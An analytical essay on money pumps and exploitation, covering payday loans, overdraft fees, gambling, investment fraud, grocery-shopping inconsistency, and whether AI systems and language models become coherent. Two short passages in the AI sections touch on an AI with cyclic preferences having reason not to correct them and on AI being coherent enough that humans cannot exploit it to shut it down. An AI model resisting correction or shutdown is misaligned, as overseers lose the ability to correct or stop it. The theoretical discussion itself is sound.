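
*CFPB Data Point* (Burke, Lanning and colleagues, 2014) tracks borrowers from one loan to the next, using 2011 and 2012 records that lenders gave the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). Borrowers renewed 82 percent of loans within two weeks. Some states make people wait a day or more between loans, but the wait hardly changed the share who borrowed again within two weeks.

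More than half of new borrowing episodes ended after at most one renewal, yet half of all loans belonged to runs of ten or more, because each long run contains many loans. If ten people take one loan each and an eleventh takes ten in a row, the eleventh accounts for half of the loans. After seven loans at a fee of $15 per $100, a borrower has paid $105 in fees for each $100 she borrowed and still owes the $100. The CFPB says that over 60 percent of loans go to people in runs of seven or more.

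Few of these borrowers were paying down their debt. In more than 80 percent of runs of two or more loans, the last loan was at least as large as the first. Among new borrowers, 20 percent defaulted in the following 11 months, and only 15 percent repaid every loan without renewing.

A lender that depends on renewals resembles the patient firm that charges $10 a month. Skiba and Tobacman (2019), in *Do Payday Loans Cause Bankruptcy?*, studied a lender in Texas whose average first loan was $279, with a fee of 18 percent. Someone who renewed that loan every two weeks for a year would pay about $1,300 in fees, or 6 percent of the average applicant's pay. The lender could not have taken that much at the start, because the median applicant had $66 in her checking account. Draining a customer mainly requires that she have savings to take, and these applicants had hardly any.

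### How a $300 loan can lead to bankruptcy

Skiba and Tobacman found that these loans nevertheless caused bankruptcies. The Texas lender approved 97 percent of first-time applicants with credit scores above a fixed threshold and rejected almost everyone below it. Applicants just above and just below the threshold should be much alike in other respects, so if those just above it go bankrupt more often, the loans are the likely cause.

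In the benchmark estimate, getting a first loan nearly doubled the annual bankruptcy rate. Other estimates of the increase range from 21 to 185 percent. Skiba and Tobacman summarise the effect as an increase of about one percentage point, so the great majority of borrowers did not go bankrupt because of the loans.

The lender had not taken everything these people owned. In a sample of 211 bankruptcy filings by its applicants, the average filer listed more than $110,000 in debts and assets of roughly the same value. Payday loans were a tiny part of the debts. Approval for a first loan added about $298 in finance charges over the following year. Skiba and Tobacman calculate that this raised the interest burden on filers' unsecured debts by about 7 percent, which they think could be enough to push someone already in difficulty into bankruptcy.

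A firm can help ruin a customer while taking only a few hundred dollars from her. The retention model leaves this out because it assumes a modest charge doesn't harm the customer's other finances. A payday lender also has limited reason to worry about the damage, because most of the debts that a bankruptcy wipes out are owed to other lenders.

The clearest increase in bankruptcy was in cases under Chapter 13, which requires a repayment plan, and particularly in cases that courts later dismissed. Bankruptcy can help a person by giving her a fresh start, but if her case is dismissed, she usually misses the main benefit, the cancellation of her remaining debts. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a similar effect on other kinds of bankruptcy.

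Studies disagree on whether access to payday loans helps or harms people. Skiba and Tobacman list three papers that generally find benefits, three that generally find harm, and four that find mixed effects or none. One of the four is their own earlier work with Neil Bhutta, which used the same credit threshold and found little effect on credit scores.

### Borrowers who expect to borrow again

Payday borrowers in one Indiana study were, on average, only slightly too optimistic about avoiding another loan. For *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?*, Allcott, Kim and colleagues (2020) studied 1,205 borrowers at 41 stores. On average, borrowers put their chance of taking another payday loan within eight weeks at 70 percent. Among those who received no reward for avoiding loans, 74 percent took one. Experts surveyed beforehand had expected borrowers to be wrong by 30 percentage points.

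The least experienced quarter of borrowers underestimated their chance of borrowing again by 20 percentage points, while more experienced borrowers were right on average. People may learn from experience, but those who misjudged their first loans and then defaulted or gave up would have been less likely to be in the stores during the survey.

Allcott and colleagues also asked borrowers how much they valued a reward of $100 for staying out of payday debt for eight weeks. Suppose a borrower thinks the reward would cut her chance of borrowing from 70 to 50 percent. She could expect $30 from it if she borrowed as usual and $50 if she cut back, but going without loans would be a hardship, so the reward should be worth about $40 to her. On average, borrowers valued the reward 30 percent more than such a calculation implies, even though they disliked risk, apparently because they wanted help to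 stop borrowing.

These borrowers are mostly sophisticated in the economist's sense, meaning that they foresee their own behaviour, but they keep paying. The consumer in Laibson's three-day example lost nothing once she had that foresight. A payday borrower may still need $300 today and have no other way to get it, even if she knows she will renew the loan in two weeks.

The study also qualifies Heidhues and Kőszegi's finding that a tiny error about one's own impatience can do a borrower great harm. Allcott and colleagues add unexpected expenses to a similar model, so nobody knows exactly when repaying will be hard. A slightly naive borrower is then only slightly more likely to delay than she expects, and her error does her little harm. In their simulations, banning payday loans makes borrowers worse off, while limits on repeat borrowing sometimes help. They warn that these results apply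 to markets that already cap the size of loans.

The results from Texas and Indiana are compatible because Allcott and colleagues measured what people expect about borrowing, while Skiba and Tobacman measured a rare outcome. A borrower can correctly expect a 70 percent chance of borrowing again without foreseeing the car repair that makes the next fee unaffordable.

### Overdraft fees and closed accounts

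A bank that lets a customer spend more than she has in her account typically charges her about $35 each time. Low, Nagypál and colleagues (2017), in *Data Point*, found that 9 percent of accounts at several large American banks had a combined total of more than ten overdrafts and refused payments in a year, and that these accounts paid 79 percent of all fees for such events.

The average for all accounts was about $70 in 2011, according to the CFPB's *Study of Overdraft Programs* (2013). If the average was similar at the banks Low and colleagues studied, frequent overdrafters paid about $600 a year each and everyone else about $16. Laibson's figure of $90 a year for a typical customer is therefore a poor estimate of what frequent overdrafters pay.

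About 90 percent of frequent overdrafters belonged to groups whose median end-of-day balance was under $450. They paid more in fees over a year than they usually had in the account. But the median customer in these groups also deposited between $1,300 and $2,700 a month, so the fees came to roughly 2 to 4 percent of her deposits. As with payday loans, the bank earns more from her wages over time than it could by taking her whole balance once.

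Many customers still end up losing their accounts. The CFPB found that banks closed 6 percent of accounts against the customer's wishes in 2011, mostly because customers had not repaid negative balances. Campbell, Martínez-Jerez and Tufano (2012), in *Bouncing out of the banking system*, counted about 30 million accounts that banks closed for excessive overdrafts between 2001 and 2005. A closure can keep someone from opening an account at any other bank for up to five years.

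The customers who lose their accounts may not be the ones who pay most of the fees. The CFPB points out that a customer can keep her account despite frequent overdrafts if she repays quickly, but can lose it after a single overdraft that she never repays. The bank also loses money when it closes an account, because it has to write off the unpaid balance and can't charge the customer any more fees.

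Customers can choose whether to let the bank charge for overdrafts on cash withdrawals and card payments. Banks closed 8.5 percent of the accounts of people who agreed, compared with 5.5 percent for everyone else. The difference doesn't show that agreeing led to the closures, because people who expect to run short of money are more likely to agree.

There is better evidence that customers get something for overdraft fees. Liberty Street Economics' *Hold the Check* (2021) reports that when some banks became exempt from limits on these fees, they charged more but also covered more overdrafts and bounced fewer checks. A customer may be better off paying the fee than having a rent payment bounce.

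Banks have cut these charges without losing the customers who pay them. The Congressional Research Service's *Congress Repeals CFPB’s Overdraft Rule* reports that revenue from overdrafts and refused payments fell by nearly half between 2020 and 2023. Regulators were pressing banks to cut the fees at the time, so the drop is weak evidence of voluntary restraint. A rule that would have cut most overdraft fees to $5 never took effect because Congress overturned it in 2025. The consumer group NCLC (2026) estimates that Americans paid $12.4 billion in these fees in 2025. Capital One and Citibank charged no overdraft fees, while Woodforest Bank collected $94 per account.

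### Borrowers who owe several lenders

Each payday lender or bank may take a moderate amount from a customer who also owes money to others. *In the Red* (Di Maggio, Ma and Williams, 2021) uses court cases about American overdraft fees to study how one lender's charges affect a customer's dealings with the next.

Some banks processed each day's payments from largest to smallest. Suppose a customer with $400 in her account makes two payments of $50 and then pays $500 in rent on the same day. In the order she made them, only the rent overdraws the account, so she pays one $35 fee. If the bank takes the rent first, all three payments overdraw it and she pays $105 in fees.

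Lawsuits forced some banks to stop doing this, while other banks that faced similar suits could continue. Di Maggio and colleagues compared neighbouring areas served by the two groups. Where banks had to stop, payday borrowing fell by $84 per borrower per quarter, or 16 percent, and stayed lower for several years. Borrowers' credit scores also tended to improve. This is good evidence that the banks' fees had led customers to borrow from payday lenders. But the change hurt some customers, because the affected banks closed more branches in poor areas.

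In a 2008 version of their paper, Campbell and colleagues used a natural experiment and found that access to payday loans increased the number of accounts that banks closed. They also found more closures in counties where banks faced more competition. The second finding fits the idea that competition gives lenders less reason to hold back, but it is a correlation, and competitive counties may differ in other ways.

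An example with invented numbers shows why no lender gains by holding back alone. Four lenders have each lent a borrower $10,000. Any of them can earn another $1,000 by lending her more, but the extra debt would make her 5 percentage points more likely to default on all her loans.

| | One of four lenders | A sole lender |
|---|---|---|
| Already owed by the borrower | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| Gain from lending more | $1,000 | $1,000 |
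| Expected loss from extra risk | $500 | $2,000 |
| Decision | Lends | Refuses |

If one of the four lenders refuses, another will make the loan. The lender that refused then bears the extra $500 of risk and doesn't get the $1,000. None of them has a reason to stop lending, even though all four can see that she is heading for default.

The best-known case is microfinance in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, where commercial lenders grew very fast before 2010, making small loans mostly to poor women. *Access to Finance in Andhra Pradesh* (2010), a survey of rural households by Doug Johnson and Sushmita Meka, found that more than four-fifths had more than one loan outstanding. Only 11 percent had borrowed from a microfinance company, and informal lenders were far more common. The companies were adding to debts that many households already had.

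In October 2010, after newspapers linked a series of suicides to pressure from debt collectors, the state government restricted how microfinance companies could lend and collect. Most borrowers stopped repaying, and the companies lost much of what they had lent. Nobody has shown how many of the suicides the loans caused. The lenders' behaviour fits the condition about rivals, but borrowers who stopped paying kept the money, so the outcome was not a drain in the usual sense.

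The collapse also produced evidence that the loans had been useful to many people. Emily Breza and Cynthia Kinnan's *Measuring the Equilibrium Impacts of Credit* (2021) examines districts outside Andhra Pradesh, where lenders that had lost money in the crisis also cut back, although borrowers there had done nothing different. Wages and household spending fell in the districts that lost the most credit. The study estimates the causal effect of losing loans, but it doesn't settle whether heavily indebted families in Andhra Pradesh had been better off with the loans.

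### A small take on every bet

A slot machine keeps only a few cents of each dollar staked, but whether that limits the player's losses depends on when she stops. Suppose she brings $300 and bets $1 at a time, 600 times an hour.

| Share of each bet the machine keeps | Average loss in two hours | Average time until $300 is gone |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $120 | 5 hours |
| 5% | $60 | 10 hours |

A player who always leaves after two hours loses half as much on the second machine, but one who stays until she has nothing left loses $300 on either machine. The smaller take per bet only makes her money last longer.

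The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll found many players of the second kind during long fieldwork in Las Vegas, described in *Addiction by Design* (2012). Gambling machine designers told her they aimed to increase "time on device", for example by making play faster and more comfortable. Heavy players said they wanted to stay in a trance-like "zone" more than they wanted to win. Some put their winnings straight back into the machine and stopped only when their money was gone. Interviews like these help explain how players lose all their money, but they can't show what share of players do.

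Online gambling operators depend on a minority of customers for most of their revenue. In David Forrest and Ian McHale's study of online gambling accounts in Britain, the top 10 percent of gamblers supplied 79 percent of revenue, and the top 5 percent just over two-thirds, according to Vixio's *UK Study Affirms Online Gambling Dependence On High-Rollers*. The University of Liverpool reports that the groups who spent most included many players from very deprived areas.

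GGB News' *U.K. Study* reports that losses reached £5,000 in a year on only 0.7 percent of the betting accounts and 1.2 percent of the gaming accounts in the sample, so most of these gamblers may not have been close to ruin. A rich person could lose £5,000 without trouble, but someone with accounts at several operators could lose much more than any one account shows.

Figures on stakes need even more care, because they count the same money each time it is bet. *New Study* (Rose 2026), a summary of research by Mark Griffiths and Michael Auer, reports that the top 20 percent of American online casino players account for 95 percent of the money bet. A player who brings $100 and bets it ten times can stake up to $1,000.

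American sports betting provides causal evidence, because states legalised it at different times after a Supreme Court decision in 2018. Brett Hollenbeck, Poet Larsen and Davide Proserpio (2024), in *The Financial Consequences of Legalized Sports Gambling*, compared credit records in states that had legalised betting with those in states that had not yet legalised it. They estimate that access to online betting raised bankruptcies by roughly 25 to 30 percent. If 40 people in every 10,000 would otherwise have filed in a year, about 10 to 12 more would file. Scott Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Gambling Away Stability*, used a similar comparison and found that households already short of money overdrew their accounts more often after legalisation. Both results depend on the states being similar in other ways, and neither shows which bettors went bankrupt or how much any one bookmaker had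 taken from them.

Gambling fits several of the conditions for draining. Losses may lead a heavy gambler to bet more to win the money back, rather than drive her away as a high fee might. If one operator leaves her with money, its rivals can take it. Forrest and McHale warn that hard limits on spending could threaten the survival of regulated operators if their biggest customers moved to unregulated sites. An operator that set such limits alone would also risk losing those customers to its licensed rivals.

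The condition about savings fits gamblers less well, because many of them earn a wage. Someone can lose everything in her account each month and come back on payday, so she is worth more to an operator than her savings. The operator may gain from keeping her employed and solvent, but it would need to know a lot about her finances to judge how much she can lose.

### Frauds that end when the money runs out

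In a common investment fraud, a stranger befriends the victim online and eventually recommends a fake trading website that shows invented profits. The fraudster often lets her withdraw a small sum at first, so that she trusts the site and pays in much more. Some people call the scheme "pig butchering", after the practice of fattening a pig before slaughter.

Letting the victim withdraw money early is a way of holding back that makes it easier to drain him later. If returning $500 persuades someone to invest $50,000, the fraudster has given up 1 percent of what he takes. Someone who studied only the first month would see a patient trader whose customer was making money.

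The FBI's *Internet Crime Report*, published in April 2025, recorded about 48,000 complaints of investment fraud for 2024, with losses of $6.6 billion, or about $137,000 per complaint. It also recorded about 18,000 complaints of romance fraud, in which someone pretends to love the victim and asks for money, with average losses of around $37,000. These averages probably overstate the typical loss, since a few huge losses raise them and people who lose little may not complain. They also don't show what share of their savings the victims lost.

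This kind of fraud meets nearly every condition for draining. The fraudster can't keep a victim indefinitely, because she will discover the truth when she tries to withdraw a large sum, or earlier if her bank or family warns her. Suppose she could send him $2,000 a month from her wages but has $150,000 in retirement savings. If there is a 10 percent chance each month that someone alerts her, he can expect to collect at most $20,000 from the monthly payments, so he does much better by going after the savings.

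The scammer also has no reputation to protect, unlike the firms in Klein and Leffler's model. He can use a new name and website for each victim, and the previous victim may be too ashamed to tell anyone.

Nothing else keeps her payments low. A bank customer who sees a $900 charge knows the money is gone, but the victim of a fake investment thinks she still owns her money and that it is growing. When she asks for it back, the scammers demand a "tax" or a release fee. If her screen shows $200,000, she may borrow $20,000 to withdraw it. Each payment seems worth making because of the ones before it, so the participation constraint doesn't protect her until she stops believing in the balance.

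Romance fraud can be slower. If the victim has only a pension, she has no large sum to hand over, and a fraudster who expects to keep her trust has reason to ask for a few hundred dollars at a time, much as the patient firm does. He can ask for more if she owns a house or can borrow.

The fraud usually ends when the victim runs out of money and credit, she realises what has happened, or her bank stops a payment. The fraudster then stops replying, and the website may disappear. Others may still approach her. The FBI has repeatedly warned about people who pose as lawyers or investigators and offer to recover a victim's lost money for an upfront fee.

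## Whether limited losses still push agents towards coherence

People who lose their savings to a fake trading site have a strong reason to change if they have anything left to protect. But most exploited customers lose far less. A small loss may push someone to become coherent, or remove her from the market if she doesn't, depending on what she loses.

Suppose an investment fund reinvests everything it earns, and its inconsistent choices cost it 1 percent of its wealth a year relative to its rivals. Its wealth relative to theirs falls to 90 percent of its starting level after ten years, 67 percent after 40 and about 37 percent after a century, so it gradually loses influence on prices.

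By contrast, a worker who loses $200 of a $40,000 wage each year can stay in the market indefinitely, because she still earns $40,000 the next year. Over 40 years she loses $8,000, or about $24,000 if she would otherwise have invested the money at 5 percent. That loss matters in retirement, but it doesn't stop her from working, shopping or keeping the same bank.

The fund's decline also depends on its rivals being more consistent. If every fund makes the same mistake, none loses ground to the others.

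An AI system could resemble either the fund or the worker. A trading program that reinvests its own profits is like the fund. A shopping assistant spends its user's money, so overpaying doesn't shrink its own resources. Overpaying will lead users to replace it only if they notice the loss, and people who pay for unused subscriptions for years may not notice.

### What a trader could take from grocery shoppers

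*The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum, 2011) estimates how much a trader could take from ordinary shoppers whose purchases contradict one another. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2024) illustrates such a contradiction with jars of coffee and boxes of eggs.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of coffee | $1 | $2 |
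| Price of eggs | $2 | $1 |
| She buys | 1 coffee, 2 eggs | 2 coffee, 1 eggs |
| She pays | $5 | $5 |
| The other month's basket would have cost | $4 | $4 |

Each month she passes up a cheaper basket that she buys in the other month. A trader who already has the first basket could sell it to her for $5 in month 1 and buy the second for $4. In month 2 he could sell her the second for $5 and buy the first again for $4. He would make $2 and end up with the basket he started with. The money pump index is this profit divided by her spending, so here it is $2 out of $10, or 20 percent.

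Echenique and colleagues applied the index to two years of checkout records from the early 1990s, covering 494 households in an American city. Of these, 396 made inconsistent choices at least once. The index was typically about 6 percent of the food spending involved, or $12.80 of the $213 spent in an average month. It was higher for older, poorer and less educated households.

Nobody actually took this money from the households. Echenique and colleagues call the trader "a fictional character" and take no position on whether markets would drive such shoppers out. A real trader would have to know months ahead what each household would buy, store the food and persuade the household to buy it from him, for about $13 a month. That figure also covers only periods in which a household contradicted itself, so multiplying it by twelve probably exaggerates what a year of inconsistency could cost.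 Even so, the result is about $154, less than the worker's $200.

Some of these households may not have been inconsistent. The study used shelf prices, but 14 percent of purchases were made at other prices, mainly because of coupons. A household that seemed to buy expensive coffee may have had a discount. In a statistical test, errors of this size could explain every contradiction in the data. The test was lenient by design, but even when the assumed errors were a fifth as large, only about 5 percent of the contradictions were too big to explain.

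The index can also understate what a trader could take, because it averages a household's contradictions. In another of Lanier and colleagues' examples, a shopper has three contradictions, worth $4, $5 and $4. The average is $4.33, but a trader could exploit the two $4 contradictions together and make $8. The average can even rise when a shopper becomes more consistent, if the small contradictions disappear.

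Lanier and colleagues also point out that a sensible person can be money-pumped. Someone who buys twice as much holiday food in December, when it costs twice as much, could save money by buying it in November. A trader could profit by storing it for her, but few people would call her irrational. The grocery index leaves out cases like this because it counts only trades in which the trader doesn't lose money in any month.

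### Bales's case against full coherence

If inconsistency costs so little, optimisation may not remove it. Bales makes this argument against the premise that advanced AI will avoid exploitation.

An agent loses nothing from an inconsistency that nobody exploits. To exploit one, other agents must know about it, want to use it and have the means to do so. If an AI has cyclic preferences over rare minerals, a trader who has no access to the minerals can't exploit them.

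Consistency also gives little protection against the ways people usually take advantage of one another. Employers rely on economic power, fraudsters on false information, investors on knowing more than the other side, and states on armies. So an adversary who can't money-pump a coherent AI may exploit it in another way.

Bales then lists the drawbacks of becoming consistent. Developers could use the time they spend removing inconsistencies to teach the AI to reason about financial markets, which might save it more money than consistency would. Calculating expected utilities also becomes impossible if the AI describes the world in enough detail. With 30 independent yes-or-no facts, there are more than a billion possible states of the world. Bales accepts that a coarser description or an approximation would help, so he doesn't think this problem is decisive.

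A third drawback arises when an AI designs its successor. Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A consistent successor must lack one of these preferences, and might prefer A to C instead. It would then pay to trade away C for A, which the first AI would regard as paying to make things worse. An AI with cyclic preferences therefore has some reason not to correct them.

Bales also notes that companies survive in competitive markets even though many of their boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. Suppose three directors rank suppliers X, Y and Z as follows.

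| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

Each director has consistent preferences, but the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each time by two votes to one. Bales infers that being exploitable through such cycles does companies little harm, or that the benefits of majority voting outweigh the harm.

The example is only limited evidence, because a company's rivals usually use the same voting method and so gain no advantage over it. Boards are also unlikely to reopen a decision immediately, and a board that chooses X over Y and refuses to vote again doesn't pay for further switches. This suggests that an organisation can avoid the losses through its procedures, without making its preferences consistent.

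Bales has two further objections. Nobody has found a money pump against agents who violate continuity. In the nearest argument, such an agent might pay a penny to avoid a terrible outcome, however unlikely it was, but the agent gets a little safety in return, so this isn't a sure loss. And even if an AI did maximise expected utility, we could predict little about its behaviour from this unless we also knew what it valued. An AI that pays to swap an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple may simply value different foods at different times.

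He does not reject the weaker claim that the risk of exploitation will push AI systems closer to coherence than they would otherwise be. The push should be strongest in situations that they are likely to encounter and where exploitation is a serious danger. An AI that trades bonds might therefore price them very consistently but keep cyclic preferences over things that nobody has offered it. The weaker claim fits the evidence on small losses much better than a prediction of full coherence does.

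### Avoiding losses without completing one's preferences

Even strong pressure to avoid losses might not make an agent coherent. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), argues that an agent can avoid some money pumps by adopting a policy, without changing its preferences.

Thornley's main target is completeness. Suppose someone can't rank a Fabergé egg against her lost wedding album, and adding a dollar to either one still leaves her unable to choose. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. It differs from indifference because, if she were indifferent, she would prefer whichever option came with the extra dollar.

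Suppose she has the egg, and a trader offers her the album for it. She doesn't prefer the egg, so she may accept. He then offers to return the egg for the album and a dollar. She doesn't prefer keeping the album and the dollar to having the egg, so she may accept again. She would then have the egg she started with and one dollar less.

Her preferences allow both swaps but don't require either, so she can follow the rule of never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. Having given up the egg, she won't buy it back at a loss, so she keeps the album. Thornley shows that this rule protects an agent from every money pump against incomplete preferences. The rule also never makes the agent act against a preference, as long as the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers and its own responses.

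A person with cyclic preferences can also protect herself with a rule about what she has held before, but that rule sometimes makes her refuse an item she prefers to the one she has. An agent following Thornley's policy never has to do this. Remembering what one has turned down also probably takes less effort than ranking everything, so an agent under pressure from small losses might well adopt the policy without going on to rank everything.

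Thornley adds that Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms assume complete preferences, so an agent with gaps in its preferences might escape them too. Bales isn't fully persuaded. He wants to model how an AI behaves rather than how it makes decisions, and suspects that the argument for completeness works for that purpose. Someone who watched only this exchange would see a woman trade an egg for an album and keep the album, as she would if she preferred it.

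### Who would pump a superintelligence

One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum asked who would money-pump a superintelligence. Most money pumps seem contrived and unlikely to arise without an adversary. The commenter suggested that financial markets or negotiations with humans might provide one, but doubted that an AI that learned to avoid losses in those settings would make all its other preferences consistent.

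Another commenter replied that the usual prediction is only that advanced AI will be coherent enough in practice that people can't rely on its inconsistencies to shut it down, not that it will be perfectly coherent. This is close to Bales's weaker claim, though it concerns the case where humans are the adversaries.

Other AI systems might be more dangerous adversaries for an AI than humans are. Bales mentions that such a system could get access to its target's source code and search it for exploitable preferences. It could also trade much more often than a grocer.

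*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) provides a formula for the most that a bettor can take in one such scheme from a system that can't lose more than it has. Let D be the largest gap between the probability the system gives an event now and the probability it expects to give after seeing new evidence. The bettor can take a share of its wealth equal to

D/(1 + D).

If D is one percentage point, the share is just under 1 percent. If a bettor did this once a year, the system would lose about as much as the investment fund does. If a bettor did it every day, the system would have less than 3 percent of its wealth left after a year, assuming it had no income and never corrected the error.

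If nothing limits what a system with inconsistent probabilities can lose, a bettor can increase its losses indefinitely by raising the stakes. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) therefore uses Dutch books only as a yes-or-no test of whether a language model's probabilities are consistent. The size of the loss depends on how much and how often the system bets, as well as on how inconsistent it is.

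### Whether developers would remove small losses

As Yudkowsky expects, developers may remove wasteful behaviour even if no adversary exploits it. They may also find it worth removing losses too small to interest a trader.

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes a direct way to train language models towards coherence. A model gives probabilities for a set of related events, and a program calculates the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee by betting against those probabilities. Training then penalises the model in proportion to that profit. Developers don't need to know which events happened, and the penalty applies even to inconsistencies that nobody would ever exploit.

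Some evidence suggests that training can also reduce inconsistency even when consistency isn't the target. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Chandak and colleagues in which rewarding models for good forecasts made their answers less exploitable. Yudkowsky predicts this sort of push towards coherence.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured how much inconsistency remained in 15 models. They asked each model for the chances that a stock's next-day return would fall within various ranges, with each question in a separate session. In one bad case, a model gave a 40 percent chance of a small fall, a 38.33 percent chance of a small rise and an 81.67 percent chance of one or the other. At those prices, a bettor could buy a ticket paying $1 on each of the first two outcomes for 78.33 cents in total, sell a $1 ticket covering both for 81.67 cents and keep 3.34 cents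 whatever happened.

The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar staked against GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9 cents against Mistral Small 3.2. These figures measure incoherence rather than money lost, because nobody could trade at the models' probabilities. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were less coherent on this test than GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released in August 2025, so general progress in AI doesn't seem to remove this kind of inconsistency automatically.

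Incoherence may persist partly because it hardly affects the results developers usually watch. More coherent models tended to be more accurate, but the models' error scores were all within about 10 percent of one another, while their incoherence differed by a factor of about 100. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have had little reason to fix the most incoherent models.

Small differences are also easy to miss when developers choose between versions of a model. Suppose one version is half a point worse than another on a test, and each version's score varies randomly with a standard deviation of two points. The worse version will score higher about 43 percent of the time. If the developers use 100 times as many questions, this falls to about 4 percent. Developers can therefore select against very small losses only if they test for them on a large scale.

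The inconsistencies may not be hard to correct. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B all 14 questions about a stock at once, its incoherence almost disappeared. When they asked one question at a time and added an irrelevant remark about a phone battery being at 70 percent, its incoherence increased. They think different training could fix the problem.

Dragonevskiy (2026) argues in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* that training can also cause inconsistency. Suppose half of a model's training texts come from an author who asserts a claim and half from one who denies it. The first writes 80 percent of the formal texts, and the second writes 80 percent of the informal ones. A model that predicts these texts perfectly will give the claim an 80 percent chance when asked formally and a 20 percent chance when asked informally. A bettor can ask informally to buy a ticket from the model for 20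 cents that pays $1 if the claim is true, then ask formally to sell it back for 80 cents. The bettor makes 60 cents whether or not the claim is true. A bigger model wouldn't fix this, because this one already does what its training rewards.

Dragonevskiy also trained small language models against an opponent that looked for profitable bets. This cut the profit from betting on a statement and its negation about a hundredfold. But half of the runs collapsed into uninformative answers until Dragonevskiy added a term to keep the models' confidence in line with the facts. A model can be perfectly consistent but uninformative if it gives every statement and its negation a 50 percent chance. Among the larger models, very low incoherence often went with near-total confidence, which can also be consistent but wrong.

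Developers could push AI systems towards coherence even if no trader did, but they would have to decide to measure coherence. They would also have to check that the systems hadn't become consistent by giving worse answers.

### Exploiters who want a weakness to last

Someone who profits from a bias has a reason to preserve it, and one way to do so is to take less. Suppose a customer could correct a costly habit by spending $300 worth of time once, and her money earns 5 percent a year. Saving $15 a year is worth $300 to her, so she will correct the habit if it costs her more than $15 a year. An exploiter who takes $90 a year will soon lose the income if she works this out. One who takes $14 a year can continue indefinitely, because correcting the habit would cost her more than it would save.

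In this case, the agent stays inconsistent because the exploiter limits how much it takes from her. This also makes it hard to infer from a small loss that her weakness is unimportant, since the exploiter may be keeping the loss small only because a larger one would make her change.

Developers face different costs because they can correct every copy of an AI at once. If ten million people use a shopping assistant and each loses $14 a year through the same weakness, together they lose $140 million a year. A $10 million repair would pay for itself within a month if the developer bore that loss. But the users bear it, and a developer that earns commission from sellers might lose money by making the assistant harder to exploit. It would then resemble a firm that gains little by teaching customers to avoid hidden charges.

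*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) models a similar problem for online platforms. When AI agents shop for consumers, a platform has less reason to serve those consumers honestly, because it can profit from the agents' biases. If it sells the best positions to the highest bidders, and AI agents favour products in those positions, it profits from the bias without needing to understand what it is doing or plan to exploit anyone.

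Experiments on AI agents in markets have mostly measured biases rather than losses from inconsistent preferences. In the simulated market of *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), agents favoured the first offer they received so strongly that responding first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. An agent that always takes the first offer may overpay, but its preferences needn't be cyclic, so the result doesn't show how much a money pump could take from it.

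These experiments do provide some evidence on whether developers remove weaknesses that sellers could exploit. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that an update to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from products in the bottom row of a page to those in the top row. A seller who had paid for the bottom row would have lost out, but the model still had a position bias that other sellers could exploit.

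A contributor to *Real-world examples of money-pumping?* expects people to notice a losing cycle after a few rounds and correct it, but other inconsistencies to remain or new ones to appear. An exploiter then has to find the next inconsistency, and the search may cost more than a few rounds of trading would earn. If the search costs less, someone could keep correcting their mistakes for years and still lose a little money every year.
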